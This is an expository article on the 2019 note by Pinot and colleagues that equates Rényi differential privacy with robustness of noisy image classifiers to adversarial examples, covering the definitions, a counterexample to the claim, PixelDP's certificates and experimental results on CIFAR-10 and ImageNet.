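# Differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples: the unified view of Pinot, Yger, Gouy-Pailler and Atif

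## The 2019 note and the two guarantees it compares

Differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples are two guarantees that researchers try to build into machine learning. Differential privacy protects the people whose records are used in a computation by requiring the result to be nearly the same whether or not any one person's record is included. Robustness protects the users of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into categories, against someone who alters an input slightly to get a wrong answer. Both guarantees limit how much an output can change when an input changes slightly.

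In *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019) argued that the two definitions coincide when stated abstractly enough, and that results from one field can therefore carry over to the other. Jamal Atif and Florian Yger worked at Université Paris-Dauphine, Cédric Gouy-Pailler at LIST, an institute of the French atomic energy commission (CEA), and Rafael Pinot at both. They posted the paper as a preprint on arXiv in June 2019 and presented it that September in Würzburg at the *Workshop on Machine Learning for CyberSecurity*, which was attached to the machine learning conference ECML PKDD. The workshop programme (MLCS, 2019) lists it as a short paper with a fifteen-minute slot. The organisers invited short statements of at most six pages to foster discussion, and did not include them in the printed proceedings.

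The 2019 note consists of only seven definitions, one claim whose proof the authors call straightforward, and a page on possible uses. The authors announce an application to image classification in their outline, but they only list practical settings and report no experiments.

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) had already seen the link. Their February 2018 paper, *On the Connection between Differential Privacy and Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, used differential privacy to build a defence called PixelDP. A year later, the French group and three co-authors wrote a longer companion paper to the note, *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*. In it, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019) credit Lecuyer's team at Columbia University with exploiting the connection, and use the same notion of robustness as the note. The note adds the common definition.

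The group had worked on differential privacy before taking up this question. Pinot's master's thesis, *Minimum spanning tree release under differential privacy constraints* (Pinot, 2018), which Yger, Gouy-Pailler and Atif helped to supervise, dates from January 2018, a month before the Columbia preprint. That March, the four of them and Anne Morvan followed it with *Graph-based Clustering under Differential Privacy* (Pinot, Morvan and colleagues, 2018), which showed how to find groups of related nodes in a network while keeping the strengths of the links private.

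### A road sign and a medical database

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier give a different answer. Lecuyer and colleagues use a standard example in which an attacker puts a small sticker on a stop sign and a self-driving car mistakes it for a yield sign. If h is the classifier, x is the picture of the clean sign and x' is the picture with the sticker, the attacker wants h(x') to differ from h(x) while keeping the distance d(x, x') small. If the attacker can change the picture by at most α, the classifier withstands the attack at x when every x' within distance α of x gets the same label as x.

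A claim of robustness means little unless one knows which distance d it uses. Counting the pixels that differ suits the sticker attack, which changes a few pixels by any amount. The Euclidean distance between the two lists of pixel values, or the largest change to any single pixel, suits attacks that spread tiny changes over the whole picture. People find these changes harder to notice.

For differential privacy, suppose a hospital answers only counting questions about its patients. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe how an analyst can still learn about one patient by asking how many patients have the sickle cell trait, and then how many patients not named X have it. If the answers are 112 and 111, Mr. X has the trait. Refusing suspicious pairs of questions may not prevent this, because a refusal can itself reveal information and detecting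 every such pair may be computationally infeasible. The hospital can instead add random noise to each count, large enough to hide a difference of one. Pinot's thesis treats randomness as essential because exact answers cannot give this protection.

Differential privacy guarantees less than the everyday word "privacy" suggests. If a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premium. Dwork and Roth do not count this as a breach, because the study would have reached the same finding without that smoker's record. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully. It also sees a lack of standards, and Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* to help with this.

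### Probabilistic mappings and the Rényi divergence

With noise, the answer to a question becomes a draw from a probability distribution. Pinot and colleagues call any such procedure a probabilistic mapping, meaning a function M that sends each input x to a probability distribution M(x), from which the output y is drawn. Privacy researchers call these randomized algorithms or mechanisms. The hospital's noisy count is one example, and a classifier that adds noise to a picture before labelling it is another. A program without noise is also a probabilistic mapping, with all the probability on a single output for each input.

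To compare M(x) with M(x') one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The authors chose the Rényi divergence, which the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961. For distributions P and Q with densities p and q, the divergence of order λ, for λ greater than 1, is

D_λ(P, Q) = 1/(λ − 1) × log ∫ q(y) · (p(y)/q(y))^λ dy

The logarithm is natural, and a sum replaces the integral when there are finitely many outputs. The ratio p(y)/q(y) is how many times more likely the output y is under P than under Q. The formula raises this ratio to the power λ, averages the result over outputs drawn from Q, takes the logarithm and divides by λ − 1. It equals zero if P and Q are the same.

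A larger λ gives more weight to the outputs where the ratio p(y)/q(y) is greatest, and D_λ never decreases as λ grows. As λ approaches 1, D_λ approaches the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over outputs drawn from P. As λ goes to infinity, it approaches the maximum divergence D_∞, which is the logarithm of the largest ratio.

Randomized response, a 1965 survey technique for embarrassing questions, is a good example of differential privacy. Ligett (2016), in *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response*, reproduces the version from Dwork and Roth's book. The respondent secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The respondent therefore gives the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and anyone who answered "yes" can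 attribute that answer to the coin flips.

Let x be a respondent whose true answer is "yes" and x' one whose true answer is "no". Then M(x) gives "yes" with probability 3/4 and "no" with probability 1/4, and M(x') gives the reverse. The ratio is 3 for the output "yes" and 1/3 for the output "no". From these two numbers one gets:

- as λ → 1: 3/4 × log 3 + 1/4 × log(1/3) = 1/2 × log 3 ≈ 0.55
- at λ = 2: log(1/4 × 9 + 3/4 × 1/9) = log(7/3) ≈ 0.85
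- as λ → ∞: log 3 ≈ 1.10

Mironov's *Rényi Differential Privacy* gives a formula for every order in between. At λ = 10 it yields about 1.07, close to the ceiling. All these values come from the same survey with the same pair of coins, so nobody can judge a divergence of, say, 0.85 without knowing its order.

### Three definitions of privacy

Pinot and colleagues set out three definitions, each more general than the last. In all of them ε is the largest divergence allowed between the two output distributions, and the condition must hold for every pair of inputs in either order. (The order matters because D_λ(P, Q) and D_λ(Q, P) can differ.)

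| Definition | Inputs compared | Condition on the outputs | Choice that gives back the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | databases x and x' that differ in one row | D_∞(M(x), M(x')) ≤ ε | |
| Metric | any x and x' with d(x, x') ≤ α | D_∞(M(x), M(x')) ≤ ε | let d count the rows that differ, and set α = 1 |
| Rényi | any x and x' with d(x, x') ≤ α | D_λ(M(x), M(x')) ≤ ε | let λ → ∞ |

Textbooks usually write the classical condition in an equivalent form without a divergence. For every set S of possible outputs, the probability that M(x) falls in S must be at most e^ε times the probability that M(x') does. Randomized response meets this condition with ε = log 3, because neither answer is more than three times as likely for one respondent as for another.

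The metric definition comes from *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics* (2013), by Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues. They wanted to protect secrets that are not databases, such as a person's location. Someone may be willing to reveal that they are in Paris rather than New York, but want to hide whether they are at the office or at the Moulin Rouge. Locations have no rows to compare, but they can be compared by geographical distance. Pinot and colleagues had made a similar change in their work on networks, where the private information is a list of link weights. They treated two lists as neighbours if no weight differed by more than a fixed amount.

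The note's definition differs slightly from the 2013 one, though the note credits the earlier paper. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues let the permitted divergence grow in proportion to the distance between inputs, so two very close inputs must give very similar outputs. Pinot and colleagues use a threshold, permitting the same divergence ε for every pair of inputs within α, however close they are. For databases this makes no difference, because two distinct databases differ in at least one row, and the bound for k rows follows by taking k steps of one row each. Pixel values can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so for images the threshold version is weaker, since it permits a divergence of ε between the outputs for two almost identical pictures. It does suit the adversarial setting, where the question is whether an attacker who can change an input by at most α can succeed at all.

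The third definition replaces the maximum divergence with a Rényi divergence of chosen order λ. Mironov proposed it partly to handle Gaussian noise, for which the ratio between the two densities is unbounded. D_∞ is then infinite and the classical condition fails for every ε, but the Rényi divergence is finite at any finite λ. Rényi guarantees are also easy to add up when an analyst runs several private computations on the same data.

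The drawback of the Rényi condition is a weaker guarantee for rare outputs. Suppose M satisfies it with λ = 10 and ε = 0.1. By Mironov's calculation, an output with probability 0.5 on one input can have a probability of up to 0.586 on a neighbouring input. An output with probability one in a million can become more than four times as likely. Under the classical condition with ε = 0.1, no output could become more than about 1.11 times as likely.

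Lecuyer and colleagues use another variant, which is common in the privacy literature but absent from the note. It adds a small constant δ to the classical bound, so the probability that M(x) falls in S is at most e^ε times the probability that M(x') does, plus δ. Mironov proved that a Rényi guarantee of order λ implies one of this kind, with ε + log(1/δ)/(λ − 1) in place of ε. For λ = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the new value is about 1.38. Values of ε from two papers are therefore not directly comparable if the papers use different definitions.

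### An image in place of the database

The definition in the second row of the table can be compared with robustness to adversarial examples because its input doesn't have to be a database. Let x range over all pictures of a given size, and let d be the Euclidean distance between pixel values, α the attacker's budget and M a classifier with noise in it. The Rényi condition then requires that any two pictures within α of each other give nearly the same distribution over labels, which is close to what a defender against adversarial examples wants. Lecuyer and colleagues had already made this connection by treating an image as a database and its pixels as the rows, before they extended the idea to other distances. A definition that uses an arbitrary metric space doesn't need rows.

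Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that "privacy" loses its ordinary sense here. They write that one can impose the condition on any learning task, "even if preserving privacy in this task has no clear semantic". In this case, the condition applies to the pixels of a single picture during classification and does not protect the people whose photographs were used to train the classifier.

The survey calculation also applies to classifiers. A noisy classifier might label the clean stop sign "stop" with probability 3/4 and "yield" with probability 1/4, and the sticker might reverse these probabilities. The maximum divergence is again log 3, about 1.10. That leaves real doubt about a survey respondent's true answer, but it is large enough for the sticker to change the car's more likely label from "stop" to "yield".

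## Stating the equivalence and checking it

The Rényi condition compares distributions, but an ordinary classifier outputs a single label. Pinot and colleagues therefore needed a definition of robustness that works for classifiers with and without noise. They found no broadly accepted definition even for classifiers without noise, so they chose one for that case and then extended it to probabilistic mappings.

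### From labels to distributions over labels

Their Definition 6 limits the prediction-change risk, a quantity that Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody formalized in 2018. Let x be a random input of the kind the classifier h will meet in use, such as a photograph of a road sign. Then h is (α, γ)-robust if

P[ some x' with d(x, x') ≤ α has h(x') ≠ h(x) ] ≤ γ

With γ = 0.05, an attacker who can change a picture by at most α can change the label of at most one picture in twenty. This condition does not depend on the correct label. In the companion paper, Pinot and colleagues explain that in practice an attacker has no access to the true distribution of pictures and labels, so researchers use substitutes for the true error rate under attack.

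Definition 7 replaces the two labels with two distributions. Let D be any measure of how far apart two distributions are. A probabilistic mapping M is D-(α, ε, γ)-robust if

P[ some x' with d(x, x') ≤ α has D(M(x'), M(x)) > ε ] ≤ γ

We recover Definition 6 by treating h as a mapping M that puts all its probability on the label h(x) (a Dirac measure) and taking D to be the trivial distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 otherwise. D(M(x'), M(x)) is then 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree, so it exceeds ε exactly when h(x') ≠ h(x), and the two conditions coincide. This works only for ε < 1, a restriction missing from the note. If ε ≥ 1, no distance can exceed ε, so every classifier would count as robust.

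The trivial distance is of little use for a classifier with noise in it. If the probability of "stop" moves from 0.75 to 0.7499, the distance is already 1. In the companion paper, the group considered the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. They thought it fitted classification best, but they chose the Rényi divergence because it is easier to compute and limits the total variation distance. By their formula, if the divergence is at most 0.1, no label's probability can move by more than about 0.22.

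### The claim and its proof

With D_λ as the measure, the note's claim is that M is D_λ-(α, ε, 0)-robust if and only if M is "almost surely" (λ, ε, α)-Rényi private, meaning that it satisfies the Rényi condition with those three values. The proof takes four steps:

1. By Definition 7 with γ = 0, the probability that some x' within α of x has D_λ(M(x'), M(x)) > ε is at most 0.
2. A probability cannot be negative, so this one equals 0.
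3. Therefore, with probability 1 over the choice of x, every x' within α of x has D_λ(M(x'), M(x)) ≤ ε.
4. This is the Rényi condition, except that it holds for almost every x instead of every x.

Each step also works in reverse, which proves the converse. The paper contains no proof beyond the remark that the equivalence "follows from the definitions".

The note doesn't define "almost surely", and the phrase is ambiguous because the privacy condition applies to pairs of inputs, while the input distribution is over single inputs. Step 4 requires the condition to hold for almost every x and every x' near it. If the condition only had to hold when both inputs were typical, it might not cover a picture of a stop sign with an attacker's sticker on it, which may have probability zero under the input distribution. Privacy would then no longer imply robustness.

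Mironov requires the Rényi privacy condition to hold for every pair of neighbouring databases, however unlikely. Full Rényi privacy therefore implies robustness under any input distribution, but robustness under one distribution implies the condition only around inputs typical of that distribution.

### The order of the two distributions

Step 4 also ignores a difference in argument order. The note's privacy definition contains D_λ(M(x), M(x')), and its robustness definition contains D_λ(M(x'), M(x)). Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, show that the divergence is symmetric only at λ = 1/2, and the note uses λ above 1. The argument order matters when x must be typical and x' need not be, but not when the condition covers every pair, because x and x' can then be swapped.

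For a counterexample, suppose there are only two possible inputs, a clean sign x and a stickered sign x' within α of it, and that only x ever occurs naturally. On x, the classifier tosses a fair coin between "stop" and "yield". On x', it always answers "stop". In the order used for robustness, the divergence is

D_λ(M(x'), M(x)) = 1/(λ − 1) × log(1/2 × 2^λ) = log 2 ≈ 0.69

for every λ. In the order used for privacy, "yield" has probability 1/2 under M(x) and 0 under M(x'), so the ratio of the two is infinite and so is the divergence. This classifier is D_λ-(α, log 2, 0)-robust, yet it violates the note's privacy condition at the typical input x for every finite ε.

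Van Erven and Harremoës use the same pair of distributions to warn about a mistake in applying the formula. Averaging only over outputs that M(x') can produce leaves out "yield". At λ = 2, this gives −1.39 instead of infinity, even though a divergence can't be negative.

Requiring the bound in both orders repairs the claim. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from the same group, makes this change without comment. It calls a classifier robust if the divergence between M(x) and M(x + τ) is at most ε for every input x and every shift τ of size at most α. This covers both orders because one can also start at x + τ and shift back. The definition also drops γ and the input distribution, so with the Rényi divergence it is the same condition as Rényi privacy, and "almost surely" is no longer needed.

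The order of the arguments in Definition 7 suits a defender because a bound on D_λ(M(x'), M(x)) limits how much likelier an error can become when the attacker replaces x with x'. For λ = 10 and ε = 0.1, an error with probability 5% on the clean picture can rise to at most about 7.4%. Privacy needs the bound to hold in both orders because either database might be the real one.

### Gaussian noise at every order

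Suppose M adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, and let the distance between pictures be Euclidean. For two pictures at distance α, the divergence is

D_λ(M(x), M(x')) = λα²/(2σ²)

Mironov proved this formula for single numbers, and Sato (2026), in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)*, gives a computer-checked proof of it. The formula depends only on the distance between the pictures, so it gives the same value in either order and the coin problem does not arise.

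With α = σ = 0.5, the divergence is λ × 0.25/0.5 = 0.5λ, which is 1 at λ = 2, 5 at λ = 10 and 50 at λ = 100. The noisy picture is therefore Rényi private at every finite order, with a different ε for each. The divergence grows without limit as λ increases, so the noisy picture never satisfies the classical condition.

A single pixel shows how quickly the ratio between the two densities grows. Suppose the pixel is 0 in x and 0.5 in x', and let y be its value after noise is added. The logarithm of the ratio is 0.5 − 2y, so at y = −1, two standard deviations below the pixel's value in x, the ratio is about 12.

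If a classifier then labels the noisy picture, the Rényi bound still holds, because further computation cannot increase the divergence. A particular classifier may have a finite D_∞ between its label distributions, but the formula doesn't give a number for it.

The bound in the 2021 paper's theorem is printed with σ in the denominator, but the proof has σ². At σ = 0.5, the printed version would give half the correct divergence.

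### Which classifiers meet the condition

A classifier that labels every picture "stop" satisfies the claim's condition with ε = 0 for every α and λ, and so does one that ignores the picture and picks a label uniformly at random. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2021 paper, calling a classifier with uniformly random output "very robust but also completely inaccurate". Adding more noise brings any classifier closer to random output, so a small ε means little without a figure for accuracy.

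If a deterministic classifier's label changes between x and x', each of the two labels has probability 1 on one side and 0 on the other, and the divergence is infinite at every order above 1. The only deterministic classifiers that satisfy full Rényi privacy are therefore constant, because one can get from any picture to any other through a chain of pictures, each within α of the last, and the label must stay the same at every step. The "almost surely" version allows the label to change as long as almost every typical picture lies more than α away from where it changes.

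A deterministic classifier can still provide a kind of privacy at individual inputs. *Robust Privacy* (2026) considers a classifier that gives the same label to every picture within some radius of x. Someone who sees only that label cannot tell which of those pictures was the input, and the paper uses the radius to measure privacy. This protects x without requiring anything of the classifier outside that radius.

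Setting γ = 0 makes the claim stricter than most robustness work. The claim doesn't apply to a defence that holds on 99 pictures in 100, which has γ = 0.01 and is useful in practice. The δ in Lecuyer and colleagues' variant of differential privacy can't replace a nonzero γ, because δ loosens the bound on output probabilities by a small amount for every pair of inputs, whereas γ exempts some inputs from the bound altogether.

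Even a small divergence can change the most likely label. If the clean stop sign gets "stop" with probability 0.51 and "yield" with probability 0.49, and the sticker reverses these, the maximum divergence is only 0.04. Under the Gaussian noise above, a label with probability 0.75 on the clean picture can fall to about 0.37. To ensure that the most likely label stays the same, the margin between the two most likely labels must also be large enough. Neither definition depends on the correct label, so a classifier that calls a stop sign "yield" with probability 0.9, with or without stickers, counts as robust.

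The equivalence also depends on defining robustness over the whole output distribution. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) study maps that show which pixels mattered most to a classifier's answer. They use the same Rényi condition for small changes to a picture, but define robustness for the average of the noisy outputs. They prove only that privacy implies robustness, as one would expect, since two quite different distributions can have the same average.

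### The same equivalence for local differential privacy

Han, Cao and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Understanding the Interplay between Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning*, proved a similar equivalence. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. The updates they send can still leak information, so researchers use local differential privacy, in which participants add the noise themselves. It applies the classical condition to any two inputs, however different, as in randomized response.

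Han and colleagues defined a matching kind of robustness using the form of Definition 7, with γ = 0 and α = ∞, and gave a proof that a classifier has it if and only if it is locally private. Their measure of distance is zero exactly when D_∞ is at most ε, so the theorem is the note's claim with λ and α taken to infinity. It has the same flaw, because the coin example meets their robustness condition with ε = log 2 but is not locally private for any ε. Their statement does not even include the words "almost surely".

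They then pointed out that this differs greatly from ordinary robustness. With no limit on α, the classifier must respond in nearly the same way to a stop sign and to any other picture. Ordinary robustness limits α because a large enough change alters what the picture shows, and the label should then change too. Keeping the old label is known as an invariance error. From this they predicted that stronger privacy would first raise ordinary robustness and later lower it.

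Their experiments on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10) produced this rise and fall. They attacked each model with a standard one-step method and measured how much its predictions changed, averaging over five runs. These results only weakly support their explanation. Invariance errors occur when a prediction stays the same when it should change, so the measure cannot detect them. The participants also added their noise to the training data, while the theorem concerns a classifier that is random when it labels a picture.

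Han and colleagues objected that the note does not discuss what its unified view means in practice, and that its general definitions cannot be used to study local differential privacy. The second objection fails, because their own theorem is a limiting case of the note's claim. The first is fairer, although the note does list possible uses. Pinot and colleagues presented the claim as a consequence of the definitions, so it could hardly contain a new defence or privacy guarantee. It gives the two fields shared terms, so that a bound from one can be interpreted in the other. For example, Mironov's formula for Gaussian noise on a database query is also the formula that Pinot and colleagues use for noise on an image.

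## Building a defence from privacy noise

The Gaussian formula gives the amount of noise needed to make two similar pictures hard to tell apart, but a classifier still has to turn a noisy picture into a label. A noisy classifier adds noise once and returns the resulting label, so the same picture can get different labels on different runs. A smoothed classifier scores many noisy copies of the picture, averages the scores for each label and returns the label with the highest average. Lecuyer's team at Columbia built a smoothed classifier, while Pinot's group mainly studied noisy ones.

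The 2019 note's claim applies directly only to noisy classifiers. Exact averaging removes the randomness, so a smoothed classifier is itself private only if it is constant. Its robustness still comes from a private procedure inside it.

### How PixelDP works

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, give the full design of PixelDP. They start from an ordinary neural network that gives each label a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1. The designer chooses the largest attack to defend against, α, and the distance that measures it, and then takes these steps:

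1. Choose where the noise goes. It can go on the picture itself, after the network's first layer, or inside a small separate network placed in front.
2. Bound the sensitivity Δ of everything before the noise, which is the most its output can move per unit of change in the picture. For noise on the picture, Δ = 1. For a linear first layer and Euclidean distances, Δ is the most that the layer can stretch any input (the largest singular value of its weight matrix).
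3. Add random noise with standard deviation σ = √2 × Δα/ε (Laplace noise) or σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × Δα/ε (Gaussian noise, for ε up to 1). Laplace noise gives the classical privacy condition, and Gaussian noise gives the variant with δ.
4. Run the rest of the network as usual. The final scores satisfy the same condition (the post-processing rule), unless a connection carries the original picture around the noise.
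5. Repeat with fresh noise and average each label's score.
6. Check whether the leading label is far enough ahead of the others.

The designer could also add the noise deeper in the network, but would then have to multiply the sensitivity bounds of all the earlier layers, which gives a very loose overall bound. Lecuyer and colleagues recommend adding the noise early.

The guarantee only requires noise at prediction time, but in practice almost none of the predictions of a network trained without noise could be certified. A network trained with noise after the first layer can learn to enlarge the values before the noise is added, so that the noise matters less. This would increase Δ and void the guarantee, so the defence constrains the first layer's weights throughout training.

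### The margin condition

Let A_k(x) be the random score of label k on picture x, and let E denote its average over the noise. Proposition 1 states that no change of size up to α can alter the predicted label k if

E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) × max E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε)δ

where the maximum is over all the other labels i.

The proof first shows that privacy limits how far an average can move. The average of a score between 0 and 1 equals the probability that the score exceeds t, integrated over t from 0 to 1. Each of these probabilities on x is at most e^ε times the same probability on x', plus δ. Integrating gives E[A_k(x)] ≤ e^ε × E[A_k(x')] + δ, and the same holds with x and x' swapped. The rest takes three steps:

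1. For the leading label, rearranging gives E[A_k(x')] ≥ (E[A_k(x)] − δ)/e^ε.
2. For every other label, the swapped version gives E[A_i(x')] ≤ e^ε × E[A_i(x)] + δ.
3. Under the margin condition, the lower bound in step 1 is greater than e^ε × max E[A_i(x)] + δ, which is the highest value that step 2 allows. Label k therefore still leads on x'.

The factor is e^(2ε) because the attacker can lower the leader's score by a factor of e^ε and raise a rival's by the same factor.

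In their main experiments, Lecuyer and colleagues set ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. For α = 0.1 and Δ = 1, this requires Gaussian noise of about σ = 0.25. With only two labels, the top label then needs an average score above 0.90. A stop sign that scores 0.75 for "stop" and 0.25 for "yield" fails this test, but it passes for attacks up to about 0.046, because ε shrinks in proportion to α when σ stays fixed. PixelDP computes this limit, called the certified radius, separately for each picture.

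Since no score exceeds 1, the δ in the privacy condition can shift an average by at most δ. The margin condition already allows for that shift, so δ is not the probability that the certificate fails, although privacy researchers often think of δ as a probability of failure. The remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the averages with a limited number of draws. With ten labels and 300 draws, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, puts every estimate within about 0.10 of the true average with 95% confidence. PixelDP uses the low end of this range for the leading label and the high end for the others. For the stop sign, it compares 0.65 with 0.35, which reduces the certified radius from 0.046 to about 0.02.

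### PixelDP on large photographs

The main test used ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Lecuyer and colleagues put a small noisy auto-encoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, in front of Google's Inception-v3 classifier. This let them fine-tune Inception instead of training it from scratch.

With noise designed for α = 0.1, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 77.5% to 68.3%. For 59% of the test photographs, the label was correct and no change with a Euclidean size below 0.09 could alter it. To the team's knowledge, this was the first such guarantee for a dataset and network of that size. With noise designed for α = 0.3, certified accuracy was 40% at distance 0.2, but accuracy on unaltered photographs fell to 57.7%. At α = 1, accuracy on unaltered photographs was 37.7%.

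A distance of 0.09 is very small. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and each photograph had 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. An attacker would reach that distance by changing one of these numbers by 0.09, or all of them by 0.00017, which is less than a twentieth of one step on the usual 0–255 scale. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 produces a distance of 1, so the certificate offers no protection against a visible sticker on a stop sign.

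PixelDP did better against the attacks the team ran. At distance 0.5, the undefended network's accuracy fell to 11%, while the PixelDP version built for α = 0.1 stayed above 60%. These figures are weaker evidence than the certificates because a stronger attack might lower them.

On CIFAR-10, PixelDP roughly matched the accuracy of adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, under Euclidean attacks. It did worse when the attacker could change every pixel by a small amount. When each pixel value could change by at most 0.01, PixelDP's accuracy was 69%, eight points lower than adversarial training's. With a limit of 0.06, PixelDP's accuracy was zero, compared with 22% for adversarial training.

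PixelDP added about 1.5% to training time. A certified prediction typically needed 300 draws of noise and took 42 times as long as a single run. About 25 draws were enough to find the leading label without a certificate, which took three times as long as a single run.

### Analysing a single noisy answer

In the companion paper, Pinot and colleagues drop the averaging and analyse the noisy classifier itself. Their Theorem 1 does the same job as steps 2 to 4 of PixelDP, but uses the Rényi divergence and allows more kinds of noise. It covers the exponential family, which consists of distributions whose density at a noise value z has the form

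exp(⟨t(z), θ⟩ − u(θ) + k(z))

θ holds the parameters, t and k are functions of z, and u(θ) makes the total probability equal 1. The theorem requires that bounded changes in z produce bounded changes in t and k. The change in the log density is then bounded too, and this bound serves as ε at every order λ.

In the simple example of Laplace noise, the log density is −√2|z|/σ plus a constant. If the attack shifts the number by at most Δα before the noise is added, the log density changes by at most √2Δα/σ, so ε = √2Δα/σ. This is PixelDP's Laplace formula rearranged. Gaussian noise needs a separate proof because its log density contains z², and a fixed shift in z can change z² by an arbitrarily large amount. That proof gives the Gaussian formula from the previous section, with Δα in place of α.

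Theorem 2 turns ε into a limit on lost accuracy. If M satisfies the Rényi condition with ε, an attack of size up to α can lower its average accuracy by at most

1 − e^(−ε) × E[e^(−H(M(x)))]

where E is now the average over pictures. H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out the label probabilities are. It is zero if one label is certain and greatest if all labels are equally likely.

The proof uses two labels drawn independently, one for the clean picture and one for the altered picture. Accuracy can fall by at most the probability that these labels differ. If p_i and q_i are the probabilities of label i on the clean and altered pictures, the labels agree with probability Σ p_i q_i. By Jensen's inequality, this is at least e^(−D−H), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and q, and H is the entropy of p. Since D is at most ε, the theorem follows.

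This bound is loose for an uncertain classifier, because two independent draws can differ even without an attack. If a classifier gives every picture one label with probability 3/4 and another with probability 1/4, the bound on the loss is 43 percentage points even at ε = 0, when an attack cannot change anything.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

The experiments used a 28-layer network and added noise to the picture during both training and prediction. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest Euclidean change that produces a wrong label. These are the accuracies after 60 steps of the attack:

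| Gaussian noise σ | Unaltered pictures | Carlini-Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.958 | 0.034 |
| 0.01 | 0.954 | 0.294 |
| 0.50 | 0.824 | 0.523 |

Pinot and colleagues also compared their networks with adversarial training, this time using 30 attack steps. Adversarial training gave an accuracy of 0.873 on unaltered pictures and 0.468 under attack. Noise of 0.32 gave 0.876 and 0.512, and noise of 0.5 gave 0.824 and 0.489. They concluded that noise could be competitive with the best defence of the time.

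The accuracies reported under attack may be unreliable. With noise of 0.01, accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack rose from 0.172 after 20 steps to 0.294 after 60, although more steps should make an attack stronger. This is possibly because the attack keeps shrinking its change to the input until the right and wrong labels are about equally likely, and a fresh draw of noise then often restores the right one. A determined attacker would accept a slightly larger change to avoid this. The paper also gives no distance limit for this attack, so the results can't be read as accuracy at a particular α.

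Theorem 1 does not fully explain the results. The group also tried noise from the exponential distribution, which has a hard lower limit. When an attack moves that limit, some outputs become impossible and the divergence is infinite, so the theorem gives no finite ε. Yet a network with this noise after its first layer kept an accuracy of 0.506 under the 60-step attack, compared with 0.484 for Gaussian noise.

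An attacker who knows about the noise can average over it when planning each step. In these tests, the attacker averaged over 80 draws. Pinot and colleagues warn that averaging over many more draws would weaken their results, though accuracy could not fall below the limit set by Theorem 2. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* later found that common attack tests gave a false sense of security about a related defence, which picks a classifier at random from a group.

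The ImageNet results were mixed. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, a network with noise of 0.1 had an accuracy of 0.301, compared with 0.100 for an adversarially trained network. Under an attack that limits the change to each pixel, the noisy network's accuracy was only 0.061, compared with 0.239 for the adversarially trained one.

### A simpler bound on lost accuracy

In their 2021 paper, Pinot and colleagues found a more direct bound using the total variation distance, which limits how much the probability of a wrong answer can rise. For Gaussian noise on the picture, the loss of accuracy is therefore at most

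2Φ(α/(2σ)) − 1

where Φ(c) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below c. When α = σ, this is about 0.38. Unlike the entropy bound, it falls to zero as the attack shrinks to nothing.

They report a guaranteed accuracy of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 against Euclidean changes of up to 0.5. Subtracting the total variation bound of 0.38 from the accuracy of 0.824 measured at σ = 0.5 gives about 0.44, so this bound alone nearly accounts for the reported figure. The check is useful because the paper's guaranteed-accuracy curves also use the Rényi bound, and because its introduction and results section repeat the misprint of σ for σ². The misprint remains in the introduction to the 2022 journal version by Pinot and colleagues.

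The same distance also yields a certificate for a smoothed classifier. Pinot and colleagues prove that the most likely label stays the same if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by more than twice the total variation distance. If the top two labels for a stop sign have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, the lead of 0.5 certifies the prediction up to about 0.64σ. With the same probabilities and noise added to the picture, PixelDP's margin condition certifies it only up to about 0.18σ. PixelDP's certified radius was therefore small in large part because of how it was calculated, and other researchers soon found tighter certificates.

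### A certificate or an average

PixelDP certifies each prediction separately, so a self-driving car could act on certified labels and refer uncertified ones to a person. A certified label may still be wrong, but apart from a small chance of sampling error, no attack within the certified radius can have caused the mistake.

The bounds for noisy classifiers concern accuracy averaged over many pictures, so they don't show which pictures an attacker can exploit. A noisy classifier can also mislabel a clean picture by chance, but it needs only one run to label a picture. In their summary, the NeurIPS reviewers urged Pinot and colleagues to make "absolutely clear" the difference between certified guarantees and the probabilistic ones in their companion paper, which the conference accepted.

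The two groups also measure distances on different scales. Lecuyer and colleagues use pixel values from 0 to 1, while Pinot and colleagues use values from −1 to 1. The second range is twice as wide, so a distance or noise level of 0.5 on Pinot's scale equals 0.25 on Lecuyer's.

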